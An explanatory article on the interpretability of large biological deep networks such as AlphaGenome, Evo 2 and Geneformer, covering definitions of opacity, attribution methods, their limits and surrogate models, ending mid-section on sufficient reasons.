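# Why deep networks trained on very large biological datasets are hard to explain fully

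## What would it mean to explain a deep network fully?

A deep network is a mathematical function made of many layers of simple numerical units. Its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets by working through examples in a process called training. In biology, these examples now come from very large datasets, such as the genomes of species from every domain of life or the gene activity of a hundred million single cells. The resulting networks predict what a stretch of DNA does, or which genes are active together in a cell. Anyone with a copy of such a network can print every parameter, but nobody has yet stated, in terms a person can follow, the procedure that those parameters carry out. Whether anyone could depends partly on what would count as stating it, and deciding that requires knowing what a network computes.

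### How a network turns an input into an output

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and one more number (the bias), and puts the total through a non-linear step. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* describes an early version, the perceptron of 1958, as a unit that returns one if the weighted sum of its inputs is over a threshold and zero otherwise. Most later networks use a less abrupt step. A common choice, written $\max(0, \cdot)$, keeps the total if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. A layer is a set of units that work side by side, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs.

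Here is a whole network with two input variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Suppose each is 1 if a certain protein sits on a stretch of DNA and 0 if it doesn't. The first layer has two units:

$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2)$

$h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$

The output is $y = h_1 - 2h_2$. The network has nine parameters: four weights and two biases in the first layer, and two weights and a bias of zero in the output layer.

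| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

So the output is 1 when exactly one of the two proteins is present. No single weighted sum can do this, because for any weighted sum the outputs in the first and last rows add up to the same total as the outputs in the two middle rows. Here the totals are 0 and 2. The network can do it because of the non-linear step. Removing that step from both units reduces the two layers to $2 - x_1 - x_2$, which is a single weighted sum.

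Whether an account of a network is complete depends on the range of inputs it has to cover. "Exactly one of the two" is a complete account of this network if each input is 0 or 1, but not if other numbers are allowed. For example, inputs of 0.3 and 0.4 give an output of 0.7, which can't be predicted from that phrase. A complete account for all numbers is that the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. The output is 0 when the sum is below 0, equals the sum when it is between 0 and 1, and is 2 minus the sum when it is above 1.

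In practice, training sets the weights. It starts from random values, computes the output for an example with a known correct answer, measures the error, and uses calculus to find how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. Suppose the weight on $h_2$ were −1.5 instead of −2, with everything else as above. For the input (1, 1), the network would give 0.5 where the correct answer is 0, a squared error of 0.25. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is $2 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 1$. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to −1.6, the output falls to 0.4, and the squared error falls to 0.16. A real training run corrects all parameters at once using a small random batch of examples, then repeats this for a great many batches.

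The final parameters depend on their random starting values and on the order of the batches, so two runs of the same code on the same data generally end with different ones. Networks with different parameters can still compute the same function. Swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the example, along with their weights and biases, changes the list of parameters but leaves every output the same. The units in a layer of ten can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways without changing the function.

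### The biology, and three networks

DNA is a long chain of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. A gene is a stretch of it that a cell can copy into RNA, in most familiar cases as a step towards making a protein. Gene expression is how much RNA a cell makes from a given gene, and it differs between a liver cell and a neuron even though both carry the same DNA. Much of the control over expression lies outside the protein-coding stretches, in regions where proteins attach and raise or lower the activity of genes that may be far away along the chain. Regions that raise it are called enhancers. A variant is a difference in the letters between one copy of the genome and another. More than 98% of the variation observed in humans falls outside the protein-coding regions, according to *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026), so its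 effects are hard to work out. Laboratories measure expression by counting RNA molecules. Single-cell methods count them separately for each cell, which yields a list of some thousands of active genes per cell.

AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, takes 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) DNA letters as input and predicts 5,930 tracks for human DNA or 1,128 for mouse. Each track is a set of values along the DNA that predicts the result of one kind of laboratory measurement in one kind of cell or tissue, such as how much RNA comes from each position or how open the DNA is to proteins. Avsec and colleagues chose such a long input because the DNA that controls a gene can lie far from it. Of 471 experimentally validated pairs of an enhancer and its gene, 465 fit within a million letters. To assess a variant, a user runs the network on the sequence with and without it and compares the two sets of tracks. The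 network matched or beat the best competing model on 25 of 26 benchmarks of variant-effect prediction.

The network has approximately 450 million parameters, according to the preprint *AlphaGenome* by Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues. An encoder holds 20% of them. It slides small sets of weights along the DNA and repeatedly halves the length until 8,192 positions remain, each representing 128 letters with 1,536 numbers. A transformer, a type of layer that combines the numbers at each position with those at every other, holds 28%. Another 15% is in blocks that process pairs of positions, because DNA folds and distant parts touch. A decoder with 25% restores single-letter resolution, and the remaining 12% produces the tracks.

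The group first trained several "teacher" networks on laboratory measurements. It then trained one more network to reproduce the teachers' predictions on DNA that the group had randomly mutated. The group uses this last network to score variants.

Evo 2 is a language model for DNA, trained to predict each letter from the letters before it, without laboratory measurements of gene activity. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe a version with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion letters and one with 40 billion parameters trained on 9.3 trillion. They used DNA from bacteria, archaea, eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants) and viruses that infect bacteria, but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes. They first trained on stretches of 8,192 letters, then extended the context, the amount of sequence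 the network can take into account at once, to one million letters.

Evo 2 assigns a probability to any sequence, so one can change a letter and see how far the probability falls. Brixi and colleagues did this around the starts of thousands of genes. The probability changed sharply when the mutation was in the three letters that mark where a protein begins. Further into the gene, the effect rose and fell every three letters, which matches the three-letter code for proteins. The network had evidently come to depend on this structure without any gene labels in its training data, but the experiment doesn't show how its 40 billion parameters implement it.

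Geneformer works on cells, with no DNA sequence in its input. The survey *Transformers for single-cell RNA sequencing* points out that, for all networks of this type, the genes active in a cell have no natural order. Geneformer's designers therefore had to supply one. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Each gene's expression in the cell is divided by its typical expression, which is the median of its non-zero values across the whole dataset. The genes are then ranked by the result, so those that are unusually active in the cell rank higher. In an invented example, a housekeeping gene with an expression of 100 in the cell and a typical expression of 120 scores 0.83, while a regulatory gene with an expression of 6 and a typical expression of 2 scores 3 and is placed ahead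 of it.

Training then hides 15% of the ranked genes and adjusts the network to identify them from a dictionary of 20,271. The current versions have 104 million and 316 million parameters, compared with 10 million in the original 2021 version, and were trained on data from about 104 million human cells. The input holds up to 4,096 genes, enough for every detected gene in 93% of those cells. Filling in hidden genes is useful only because it produces a network that other researchers can adapt to questions for which they have little data. Chen and colleagues report that an earlier version produced candidate treatment targets for a heart-muscle disease, and that acting on those targets improved contraction in laboratory-grown cells.

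### Four things that go by the name of explanation

These networks are hard to explain even when they are openly available. The Evo 2 group has released the model's parameters, training code and data, and anyone who accepts the terms can access AlphaGenome for non-commercial use through Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Someone who asks for an explanation of such a network could still receive any of four quite different kinds of answer.

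One kind of full explanation is a printout of every computation that led from an input to an output. For the two-input network, this is one row of the table above. AlphaGenome's would be far longer. Each DNA letter enters as four numbers, three of them zero, and the first layer applies 768 sets of weights, each 15 letters wide, at every one of the million positions. That is about 48 billion multiplications in the first layer alone, which would take a person about 1,500 years at one per second.

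The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a human to examine each step. Creel objects that for a long program this would take longer than a human life, and that even a finished examination might not reveal how the steps work together or how much each contributed. A stricter test from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, which Creel also discusses, requires that a person could step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The two-input network passes this test. But tracing one prediction doesn't show that a whole program is transparent, because a trace follows only one path through it. A program might have only one path that anyone can follow, such as one that ends immediately in an error message, and that would not make the rest of the program transparent.

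Another candidate is the training code, which is usually short and, for Evo 2, public. It describes how parameters change in response to data, not what the finished network does. Creel notes that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the learning produces, and that writers who call such systems transparent may mean either. The correction rule that moved a weight from −1.5 to −1.6 does not contain the rule "exactly one of the two". If the right answer in the last row of the table were changed from 0 to 1, the same code would push the network towards "at least one of the two" instead.

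People also call an account of a single prediction an explanation. Avsec and colleagues give a good one of AlphaGenome's prediction about a small DNA insertion found in some patients with T-cell leukaemia. The insertion lies near *TAL1*, a gene that can drive the cancer, and AlphaGenome predicts that it raises the gene's expression, which agrees with earlier laboratory work. To see what the prediction depended on, they used in-silico mutagenesis, replacing the letters around the insertion one at a time in the computer and recording how the prediction changed. In the normal sequence, no change within 40 letters had a predicted effect on *TAL1*. In the patients' sequence, the letters that affected the prediction formed a binding site for the protein MYB, as the laboratory work had found. A second site nearby, similar to those of another protein family, also affected the prediction, but its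 role is unknown.

This may be all a geneticist needs, but it covers only one insertion in one type of blood-forming cell. It doesn't show what the network would do with a MYB site elsewhere in the genome, with two of them, or in a neuron.

A full explanation of a deep network is a description of its learned procedure that a person can follow and that gives the network's output for every input. AlphaGenome's 450 million parameters, together with the rules for its layers, give the output for every input, but no person can follow them. The account of the MYB site is easy to follow but covers almost none of the inputs. Collecting such accounts could not produce a full explanation, because AlphaGenome accepts $4^{1{,}048{,}576}$ different sequences, a number with more than 631,000 digits. The description would have to be general in the way that "only the sum of the inputs matters" is general.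 Researchers have isolated parts of the inner workings of both Evo 2 and Geneformer, but a list of parts still falls short of describing how a whole network works.

The definition is deliberately demanding. A statement that gives nearly the right output for nearly all the inputs that occur in nature would be only a partial explanation, though it could be very useful, and someone could reasonably settle for it. The condition that a person can follow the statement is also imprecise, because it doesn't specify which person, with what training, or in how much time. Philosophers who write about opacity have had to deal with the same question.

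### Opacity

Most later writers start from two definitions that Humphreys published in 2009. Greif reproduces both in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. A process is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not know, at that time, all of the process's "epistemically relevant elements", meaning those that matter for judging its results. The process is *essentially* opaque to the agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

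Both definitions of opacity refer to an agent. The two-input network is opaque to someone who has seen only its outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1), but it stops being opaque once that person reads its nine parameters and works through them. Plain opacity can therefore end when the agent learns more. Essential opacity can't end that way, but it also depends on both the process and the agent. Greif takes "essential" to mean that the agent has no realistic way around its actual limits, and warns against reading it as a property of the process alone or as something that would hold in every possible world. Humphreys himself allowed for agents other than humans, and thought some computer-based science might be accessible to AI systems but not to people. Opacity also depends on what the agent wants to know, because that determines which elements are relevant. A clinician with one patient's variant and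 an engineer looking for a fault may lack different knowledge about the same network.

Humphreys's definitions do not specify where in a computer system the missing knowledge lies. Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that may be missing, setting aside cases in which somebody is hiding information or the user lacks training. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data.

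A system can have any of these without the others, as two of Creel's examples from astronomy show. The first is a structural failure. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran one model through two standard software packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors that had gone unnoticed even though everyone involved knew the mathematics. The second is a failure of the run. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of telescopes that hang from balloons, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal these flips.

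A deep network's code is often open to inspection, an engineer can log a run in as much detail as disk space permits, and the learning algorithm is familiar. But researchers do not know the algorithm the network has learned, and for this reason Creel concludes that deep networks lack functional transparency. A full explanation, as defined above, would describe that learned algorithm.

Anders Søgaard, who works on language processing and philosophy, further distinguishes two kinds of opacity within the functional level. A network has inference opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it produces the outputs it does from its inputs. It has training opacity when they cannot say how, in general, its parameters resulted from its training data. He compares the corresponding explanations to two ways a doctor might explain a cancer diagnosis. The doctor could point to a patch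 on the scan that looks like a tumour, or could say that earlier patients with the same symptoms turned out to have cancer.

A model can have one kind of opacity without the other. In a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method, each parameter is little more than a frequency in the training data, and anyone can recompute it by counting. This remains true when the classifier has a million parameters, although Søgaard holds that size alone then makes its inferences opaque. Deep networks have both kinds of opacity. Explaining AlphaGenome's training involves an extra step, because the network that scores variants learned from the outputs of other networks. Tracing one of its parameters back to a laboratory measurement would require going through those networks as well.

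A full explanation addresses only inference opacity. Someone who knows that the small network computes "exactly one of the two" still can't tell from that which training examples moved the weight on $h_2$ to −2, or in what order they came.

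## Why is it hard to say which of a million input variables mattered?

Even without a full explanation of a network, researchers can ask which input variables a particular prediction depended on. They usually answer with an attribution, which gives each input variable a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the prediction. Avsec and colleagues did something similar for the insertion near *TAL1*, but only for the letters close to it. A prediction can depend on any of AlphaGenome's million input letters, alone or in combination.

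### How many changes there are to try

The most direct way to find out whether a letter mattered is to change it and run the network again. In a sequence of one million letters, each letter can become any of three others, which makes 3 million single changes. A double change is a choice of two positions and a new letter at each, so the number of double changes is

$\binom{1{,}000{,}000}{2} \times 3^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{12}$

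or 4.5 trillion. For triple changes the number is $\binom{1{,}000{,}000}{3} \times 3^3$, about 4.5 quintillion. The table gives the time needed to try them all at one second per change.

| Letters changed at once | Number of changes | One processor | 1,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million | 35 days | 50 minutes |
| 2 | 4.5 trillion | 143,000 years | 143 years |
| 3 | 4.5 quintillion | 143 billion years | 143 million years |

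Avsec and colleagues report that AlphaGenome scores a variant in less than a second on an NVIDIA H100, a processor that many AI data centres use, so one second per run is a slight overestimate. The runs are independent, so a thousand processors would finish a thousand times sooner. But each extra letter changed at the same time multiplies the work by about a million. At one second per run, a million processors would need 52 days to test every double change and 143,000 years to test every triple change.

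Predicting the effect of every single-letter change is feasible, even for a whole genome. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) contains predictions for all 9 billion such changes in human DNA, which would have taken one processor 285 years at one second each. The results fill a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. Nobody is likely to produce a similar atlas of pairs, because there are about 27 quadrillion pairs of changes within a million letters of each other, three million times the number of single changes.

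### Three ways to score an input variable

The common methods all need the network's output for an input $x$ to be a single number, $f(x)$. AlphaGenome outputs thousands of tracks, so the user has to choose a number, such as the total RNA it predicts from one gene in one type of cell. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), a review of networks that predict gene regulation from DNA, warns that different ways of reducing a track to one number can give very different scores.

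**In-silico mutagenesis** tries the single changes one by one. The score for putting letter $b$ at position $i$ is

$\Delta_{i,b} = f(x_{i \to b}) - f(x)$

where $x_{i \to b}$ is the sequence with that one replacement. The score is exactly the change that the network predicts, with no approximation. Avsec and colleagues applied this to a short stretch of the gene *U2SURP*, and the letters with large scores spelled out known signals for splicing, the step in which a cell cuts an RNA molecule and joins the pieces it keeps.

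**Gradient methods** replace the separate runs with calculus. The procedure that finds the slopes of the error during training can also give the slope of the output with respect to each input:

$g_i = \partial f / \partial x_i$

One forward and one backward pass through the network produce the slopes for all the inputs, whether there are a thousand or a million. But a slope describes the effect of a tiny change, and DNA letters can't change by tiny amounts. The letter A enters the network as the four numbers (1, 0, 0, 0), and the slope describes what would happen if the 1 became 0.999, which matches no real letter. Nagai and colleagues report that this mismatch adds spurious components to the scores. They also note that slopes become unstable when the learned function is rough on a small scale, which can happen even in a network that predicts well on new data.

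**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. The user first chooses a baseline, a value that stands for each variable's absence. Starting with every variable at its baseline, one switches them to their actual values one at a time and records how much the output changes at each switch. A variable's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of switching. In symbols, with $N$ for the set of all $n$ variables and $v(S)$ for the output when only the variables in $S$ have their actual values,

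$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)]$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in $S$ come before variable $i$. The scores always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. A million variables have $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ subsets, a number with 301,030 digits, and exact Shapley values are formally hard to compute for many kinds of model. Programs such as the widely used SHAP estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

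A cheaper method called Integrated Gradients moves all the variables from the baseline $b$ to their actual values together, in small steps, and adds up the slopes on the way:

$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)\,d\alpha$

These scores also add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.

### When either of two causes is enough

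The two-input network in the previous section computed "exactly one of the two" with the output $h_1 - 2h_2$. Changing the weight on $h_2$ from −2 to −1 gives the logical "or", $h_1 - h_2$, which is 1 if at least one protein is present. Suppose both proteins are present, so $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and the output is 1.

Removing either protein alone leaves the output at 1 because the other is still there, so in-silico changes give each protein a score of zero. The gradient is also zero for both, since a small rise in either input raises $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally and the two effects cancel. These scores would lead someone to conclude that neither protein mattered, but removing both lowers the output to 0.

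Shapley values avoid this mistake. With a baseline of 0, switching on $x_1$ first raises the output from 0 to 1, and switching on $x_2$ afterwards adds nothing. In the other order, $x_2$ adds 1 and $x_1$ adds nothing. Each variable's Shapley value is the average of its contributions in the two orders, which is one half. Integrated Gradients gives the same answer, because the output rises during the first half of the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then stays constant.

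But the halves don't show that either protein was enough on its own. Each variable also gets one half in a network whose output is $h_2$ alone, which is 1 only if both proteins are present, because whichever variable comes first adds nothing and whichever comes last adds 1.

| Score of each variable when both are 1 | "Or" | "And" |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when it alone is removed | 0 | 1 |
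| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, baseline 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | ½ | ½ |

A researcher who plans to block one of the proteins needs to know which of these networks is the right one, and the Shapley values are the same for both. A quantity that does separate them is the interaction

$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$

which is −1 for "or", +1 for "and", and 0 for any network that simply adds up separate contributions. Computing it requires changing both variables at once, so it runs into the count of double changes.

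These scores of one half also depend on the baseline. SHAP uses examples from the training data as baselines and averages over them. If all four combinations of the two proteins are equally common, the "or" network already outputs 1 for three of the four baselines, and each variable's score drops from one half to one eighth. For DNA, the right baseline isn't obvious, because every position holds some letter.

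Real regulatory DNA can contain something close to an "or". In *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models* (2024), Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues studied a network that predicts how open DNA is to proteins. They found that nearby binding sites for the protein AP-1 were partly redundant. Destroying two sites lowered the prediction by more than the effects of destroying each alone would suggest. If two sites were completely redundant, a scan that changes one letter at a time would score every letter in both at zero.

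An AP-1 site has six letters that matter strongly, and each can change in three ways, so 18 single changes disable it. If two sites are fully redundant, a double change reveals the dependence only when it disables both, and $18 \times 18 = 324$ double changes do this. They make up about one in 14 billion of the 4.5 trillion possible double changes.

The search can be narrowed. Researchers who suspect two particular sites can test them together in one run, and those with no candidates can overwrite larger pieces of the sequence. AlphaGenome's input divides into 8,192 blocks of 128 letters, which make about 33.5 million pairs. At one second per run, a thousand processors could test every pair in a little over nine hours. This would identify only the blocks, not the individual letters, and the replacement letters might form a new binding site. If three blocks were redundant, finding them would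 take 92 billion runs, or nearly three years on the same processors.

### Different networks with the same scores

The "or" and "and" networks are small examples of a more general problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied attribution methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the network is a sum of functions of one variable each, every variable gets the score its own function would get alone.

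The theorem applies when someone uses the scores to predict how the output responds to a small change in one variable, such as whether raising it would raise the output. It assumes that the variable can take a continuous range of values and that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood of those small changes. It also assumes that the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with a simple piecewise-linear shape outside it. Moderately large networks built from $\max(0, \cdot)$ units meet this last condition.

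Now take any rule that looks only at the scores and decides between two candidate behaviours, say "rising" and "falling". Let sensitivity be the rule's worst-case chance of being right over all the falling networks, and specificity its worst-case chance of being right over all the rising ones. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$

If a rule detects every falling network at least 90% of the time, its guaranteed detection rate for rising networks is therefore at most 10%. Guessing "falling" at random 90% of the time and "rising" the other 10% gives the same guarantees.

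The proof constructs a network for any combination of score and local behaviour. For example, with one variable, let the baseline be 0 and the actual value 1. Completeness forces the score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever the output does between those two points. One network's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual value and keeps rising. Another's also starts at 0, but climbs to 1.5 at the halfway point, then falls to 1 at the actual value and keeps falling. The variable gets a score of 1 in both networks, but increasing it slightly beyond its actual value raises the first output and lowers the second.

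This is the worst case over all possible networks, and training might rarely produce such networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables of measurements, including one on where proteins are located in *E. coli* cells, and three were sets of images. They moved each variable up and down within 10% of its range and tested whether its score predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

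For small changes to the input, the plain gradient can be more accurate than elaborate methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The gradient is the slope at the actual input, so it must be right for a small enough change. The other methods' scores also depend on what the network does at a baseline that may be far from that input, and this can outweigh the local behaviour.

The theorem doesn't quite cover DNA, because each position has only four possible letters. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to variables with "more than a few distinct values", but it's unclear whether four is enough. The table above shows that Shapley values can fail in the same way with just two values per variable, so having only four letters is probably little protection.

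Researchers can still choose a precise question and run the network enough times to answer it. Suppose the question is whether a 5% change in a variable can move the output by more than 1%, in a network whose output never changes faster than its input. For one variable, the formula in the paper gives a 92% chance of detecting the effect with five runs at random points. For ten variables together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs are needed, and this number grows exponentially with the number of variables. In-silico mutagenesis is a direct test of this kind. A DNA letter has only three alternatives, so trying all three shows every effect of changing that one letter in a given sequence. The number of runs becomes impractical only when testing combinations of letters.

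### Fitting a simpler model around one sequence

Testing combinations by the thousand produces more results than a person can read. Seitz and colleagues deal with this by fitting a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network in the neighbourhood of one sequence. Their method, SQUID, first makes 100,000 copies of the sequence, changing each letter with a probability of 10%, and runs the network on every copy. It then fits the surrogate to the results, and the researcher reads off the surrogate's parameters. The basic surrogate is

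$z = \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_{i,x_i}, \qquad \hat{y} = g(z)$

Each possible letter at each position has its own parameter $\theta$. The surrogate adds up the parameters for the letters present, and a smooth curve $g$ turns the total $z$ into a prediction $\hat{y}$. Another component describes how widely the network's predictions scatter around the curve.

Seitz and colleagues included the curve because the effects of damage level off. Two or more changes to the core of an AP-1 site nearly always lowered the network's prediction to near background, so further changes could lower it little more. In one representative sequence, the surrogate with the curve accounted for 86% of the variation in the network's predictions, compared with 58% for a straight-line surrogate of the type used in LIME, an older general-purpose method for explaining networks.

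Because SQUID changes many letters at once, it can also test combinations that a single-letter scan misses. If a sequence has two AP-1 sites with six important letters each, about 22% of the copies, or some 22,000, have damage in both sites and so test their joint effect. To measure these effects, Seitz and colleagues added a parameter for every pair of letters and fitted the surrogate to 50 sequences that each had two AP-1 sites. The two sites interacted negatively, like the inputs of an "or". Letters within one site interacted positively, like the inputs of an "and", because a single wrong letter can disable the site.

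The signs of the interactions depend on the surrogate's form. In one sequence with three AP-1 sites, some pairs of sites interacted positively and others negatively when the surrogate included the curve $g$. Without the curve, every pair seemed to interact positively and about equally strongly, because the pair parameters had to account for the levelling-off. The network was the same in both cases, so a claim that two sites are redundant depends partly on the scale chosen to measure redundancy.

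Most of the tests compare SQUID with other ways of scoring single letters. In one, Seitz and colleagues took 50 stretches of human DNA with the same AP-1 site and measured how much each method's scores varied between stretches. SQUID's scores varied markedly less than those from in-silico mutagenesis, gradients or LIME. Tests like this with other proteins and networks gave similar results. In another test, they kept training a network long after its accuracy on new data had stopped improving, and SQUID's scores changed less than those of three gradient-based or Shapley-based methods.

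They also compared the scores with laboratory measurements of single-letter changes in 15 disease-associated regions. The table gives the average correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Network | Gradient | In-silico mutagenesis | SQUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enformer | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Basenji-32 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| ResidualBind-32 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

SQUID scores better each time, but this isn't evidence that it explains the network better. In-silico mutagenesis reports exactly what the network predicts for a single change, so a method that agrees better with laboratory results must be departing from the network's predictions. Seitz and colleagues think SQUID smooths over fluctuations that are probably noise. That is useful to a geneticist, but an engineer who wants to know why the network gave a strange prediction may be looking for those fluctuations. The consistency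 test has a similar weakness, because a method that returned the same textbook pattern for every sequence would get a perfect score. Seitz and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the variation between sites is biological.

The main practical limit is computation. Seitz and colleagues had computational difficulties with pair parameters on sequences longer than about 100 letters, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. For a million letters, a surrogate would need 4.5 trillion pair parameters, one for each possible double change. Seitz and colleagues recommend SQUID for close study of particular sequences, and Nagai and colleagues also regard surrogates as limited to focused regions.

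### Input variables that vary together

More computation does not help when the training data don't determine which variable a network should use. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every training example. The functions $y = x_1$, $y = x_2$ and $y = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ then fit the data equally well, and the random start of training may determine which one the network learns. An attribution can therefore correctly identify the variable the network uses without showing which variable actually matters.

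Neighbouring genetic variants are often inherited together because chromosomes pass from parent to child in long pieces. If two variants always appear together in a dataset, comparing people cannot separate their effects. Nagai and colleagues describe attempts to improve networks by training them further on the DNA and gene expression of individual people. Predictions improved for the genes and people in the data but transferred poorly to other genes and populations. The researchers attribute this to ancestry, shared inheritance and natural selection, which leave only a narrow and highly correlated set of differences to learn from.

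One could still run the network on a sequence with variant A but not B. However, if the training data included no such sequence, the prediction reflects how the network happens to extrapolate. Nagai and colleagues make the same point about computationally altered sequences in general. When an altered sequence is unlike the training data, a misleading interpretation may come from the network's poor prediction rather than a fault in the interpretation method.

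Shapley values depend on how absent variables are filled in. For example, suppose the network is $y = x_1$, and in the data $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and are 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), the output is ½ above average, and the scores have to add up to that ½. One version of the method fills in absent variables independently of the known ones, and gives the full ½ to $x_1$. Another fills them in from examples that match the known variables. Knowing $x_2$ is then as good as knowing $x_1$, so each gets ¼, even though the network doesn't use $x_2$. Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this second version can give large scores to irrelevant variables. The independent version avoids that, but it runs the network on combinations that never occur in the data.

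One partial solution is to score correlated variables as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a single group of correlated variables is enough to make ordinary additive scores fail, even for very simple functions. It also proves a positive result for scores assigned to groups. Group scores are more reliable because they are less specific. A score for a block of twenty variants that people inherit together doesn't show which of the twenty to edit.

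The same difficulty probably affects networks that take gene activity as input, because genes under common control rise and fall together. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology*, cite a case in which different attribution methods gave different top genes for telling tissues apart. They explain such disagreements by the methods' different assumptions, and add that changing the baseline or rerunning the same method can also alter the scores. Correlation between genes would make these inconsistencies worse, because many different lists of genes can distinguish the same tissues.

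### What attribution does find

Attribution still works well on narrower questions. A common one is whether a network has learned a particular motif, a short pattern of letters that a protein recognises. According to *Off the deep end*, an article on deep learning in gene expression research, deep networks "reliably reveal the binding motifs" of regulatory proteins. The motif doesn't have to be in the training labels. Cells mark the end of many RNA molecules with a standard signal, and Avsec and colleagues used in-silico mutagenesis to show that AlphaGenome depends on it, although they had not trained the network on data about that process.

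Motifs are easier to identify because they recur, so scores that are too noisy to trust at one position can be averaged over many. Seitz and colleagues computed scores around 50 binding sites for the protein Nanog in mouse DNA, using in-silico mutagenesis, SQUID and a third method. At any single site, the scores had many peaks besides the motif, some of which looked like noise. Averaged over all 50 sites, the scores from each method clearly showed the Nanog motif, along with a fainter pattern that probably reflects how DNA wraps around proteins in the cell. Google DeepMind has used AlphaGenome's predictions to compile over 2,500 recurring motifs and their locations in the genome. *Tangermeme* (Schreiber, 2026) describes a software toolkit for extracting such patterns from trained networks.

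The reliability of attribution is easier to establish for motifs that biologists already know, because laboratory work provides an independent answer. But Chen, Yang and colleagues warn that researchers often show only the examples in which high scores match known biology, which can make the evidence look better than it is. The benchmark for SQUID has a milder form of this problem. Seitz and colleagues selected sites where another attribution method had already found a strong motif, so the benchmark can't measure how often attribution misses a site altogether. Attribution would be most likely to miss redundant sites.

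Finding motifs also doesn't show how they combine. *Learning and interpreting the gene regulatory grammar in a deep learning framework* points out that much of the early success came from networks that predict where individual proteins bind, but an enhancer can contain many binding sites in various arrangements. To study these arrangements, researchers can place motifs in random DNA and average the network's predictions over many random backgrounds, so that accidental patterns in any one background cancel out. Seitz and colleagues did this with the motifs for Nanog and another protein, Sox2, placed 0 to 32 letters apart. The strength of the interaction rose and fell with distance, matching the turns of the DNA double helix.

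That result describes how the network behaves across many sequences, which a score for one prediction cannot do. But it covers only one pair of motifs, and 2,500 motifs make about 3.1 million pairs. SQUID usually uses 100,000 runs per pair. If each run took one second, a thousand processors would need about ten years to test every pair at a single distance.

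## How much computation does an exact explanation take?

An attribution can give a score of zero to every variable that mattered, as in-silico changes did for the two redundant proteins in the "or" network. Some computer scientists therefore study explanations that are exactly true or false of a network. One example is a list of input variables whose values together determine the output, whatever values the other variables take. Checking such a list requires no baseline or choice of scale. But nobody knows a fast general method for finding the shortest list for a deep network, and there are good mathematical reasons to doubt that such a method exists.

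### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A *sufficient reason* for a prediction is a set of input variables whose actual values fix the output, whatever values the other variables take. A *contrastive reason* is a set of variables that can change the output if their values change while the others stay the same. Most predictions have many of each, and researchers usually want the smallest because a short list is easier to read. Both definitions apply only to outputs that fall into categories, so a user of AlphaGenome would have to create some, for example by asking whether a gene's predicted expression is above a chosen level.

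Suppose the "exactly one of the two" network gets a third protein:

$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad h_3 = \max(0,\; x_3)$

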